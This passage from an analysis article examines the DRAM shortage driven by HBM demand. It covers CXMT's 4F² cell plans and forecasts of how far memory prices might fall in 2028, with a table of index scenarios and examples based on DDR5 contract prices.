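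HBM makes a large improvement in 2027 harder. TrendForce expects HBM's share of the big three's DRAM wafers to rise from 23% in 2026 to about 30% in 2027, The Next Investment reports. Conventional DRAM's share would fall from 77% to 70%, so the makers would need 10% more wafers in total just to keep the number used for conventional DRAM the same. TrendForce expects HBM supply to grow by 65.7% in 2027 and PC memory supply to shrink by 7.9%. For PC makers, the shortage should therefore get worse before it gets better, as Tan said in September.

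Handy attributes the shortage to demand forecasts that memory makers made two years ago, which shaped today's production and turned out to be too low. By the same reasoning, production in 2028 will reflect forecasts made in 2026, in the middle of a boom. If those forecasts are too high, a glut will follow.

CXMT is the hardest supplier to predict. It has no obvious reason to limit its supply of conventional DRAM to protect its rivals' margins. EconoTimes reports that most of China's planned chip capacity should become available within two years, or by late 2028. 第一财经 reported in October that CXMT was close to introducing a memory cell design called 4F² and wanted to sell high-end server memory.

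A 4F² cell takes up the area of four squares, each as wide as the smallest feature the factory can print. The usual design takes up six, so in principle the new one fits 50% more cells into the same space. Micron's technology chief said the company had studied the idea for 20 years and saw no workable way to keep shrinking it. Micron competes with CXMT, but the objection is serious because a design that can't shrink would soon lose its advantage. The objection would matter less in 2028, when customers will care about how much DRAM CXMT can deliver that year.

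Other small suppliers are already adding conventional DRAM. Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond have been filling gaps in consumer DRAM supply while the large makers concentrate on servers.

### How far would prices fall?

The 20–30% fall in prices that Kang forecasts would still leave memory far more expensive than it was before the shortage.

By TrendForce's figures, the price of conventional DRAM will end 2026 at about 408 on the index. At the midpoints of the increases TrendForce forecast on 18 November, it would rise another 19% in 2027, to about 486. The table shows where the index would stand after falls of different sizes in 2028. The middle column assumes that prices don't change in 2027, which is closer to Kang's view.

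| Change in 2028 | If prices are flat in 2027 | If prices rise 19% in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 408 | 486 |
| Down 20% | 326 | 389 |
| Down 30% | 286 | 340 |
| Needed to return to 100 | Down 75% | Down 79% |

After a 30% fall, a large buyer would therefore still pay about three times the average price of late 2025. The Nikkei figures start from the higher prices at the very end of 2025 and show only that prices "more than doubled". If prices had exactly doubled and then stayed flat in 2027, a 30% fall would leave them 40% higher than at the end of 2025. With TrendForce's 19% rise before the fall, they would be 67% higher. Taking these measures together, a cautious estimate is that prices after the fall would be about twice those at the end of 2025.

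The figure is higher for one common chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5. Its contract price was $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to numbers that Team Group cited. A 30% cut would lower the price to $33.60, nearly four times the October 2025 price.

The makers could still earn large profits after such a fall. If costs stayed the same, a 30% price cut would lower Micron's gross margin only from 87% to 81%. Kang therefore does not call this a glut. Kang thinks memory that now goes to servers would return to phones, cars and other products, and prices would become more normal as it did.

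If the downturn follows the pattern of earlier ones, Handy says, gross margins could go from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters. If costs didn't change, prices would have to fall by more than 80% for that to happen, which fits his forecast that they will return to 2024 levels. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* also reports a prediction that prices could return to "pre-AI pricing", but cautions readers not to get carried away.

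The outcome depends partly on how many lost buyers return. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026, and PC shipments are falling too, so many people are presumably keeping old devices they would like to replace. Their purchases would slow a fall in prices long before it reached 80%. But a 30% fall might not be enough to bring them back. If prices stay flat in 2027, a 30% fall after that would leave DRAM a little below its price in the second quarter of 2026, which makers of cheap phones were already struggling to pay.
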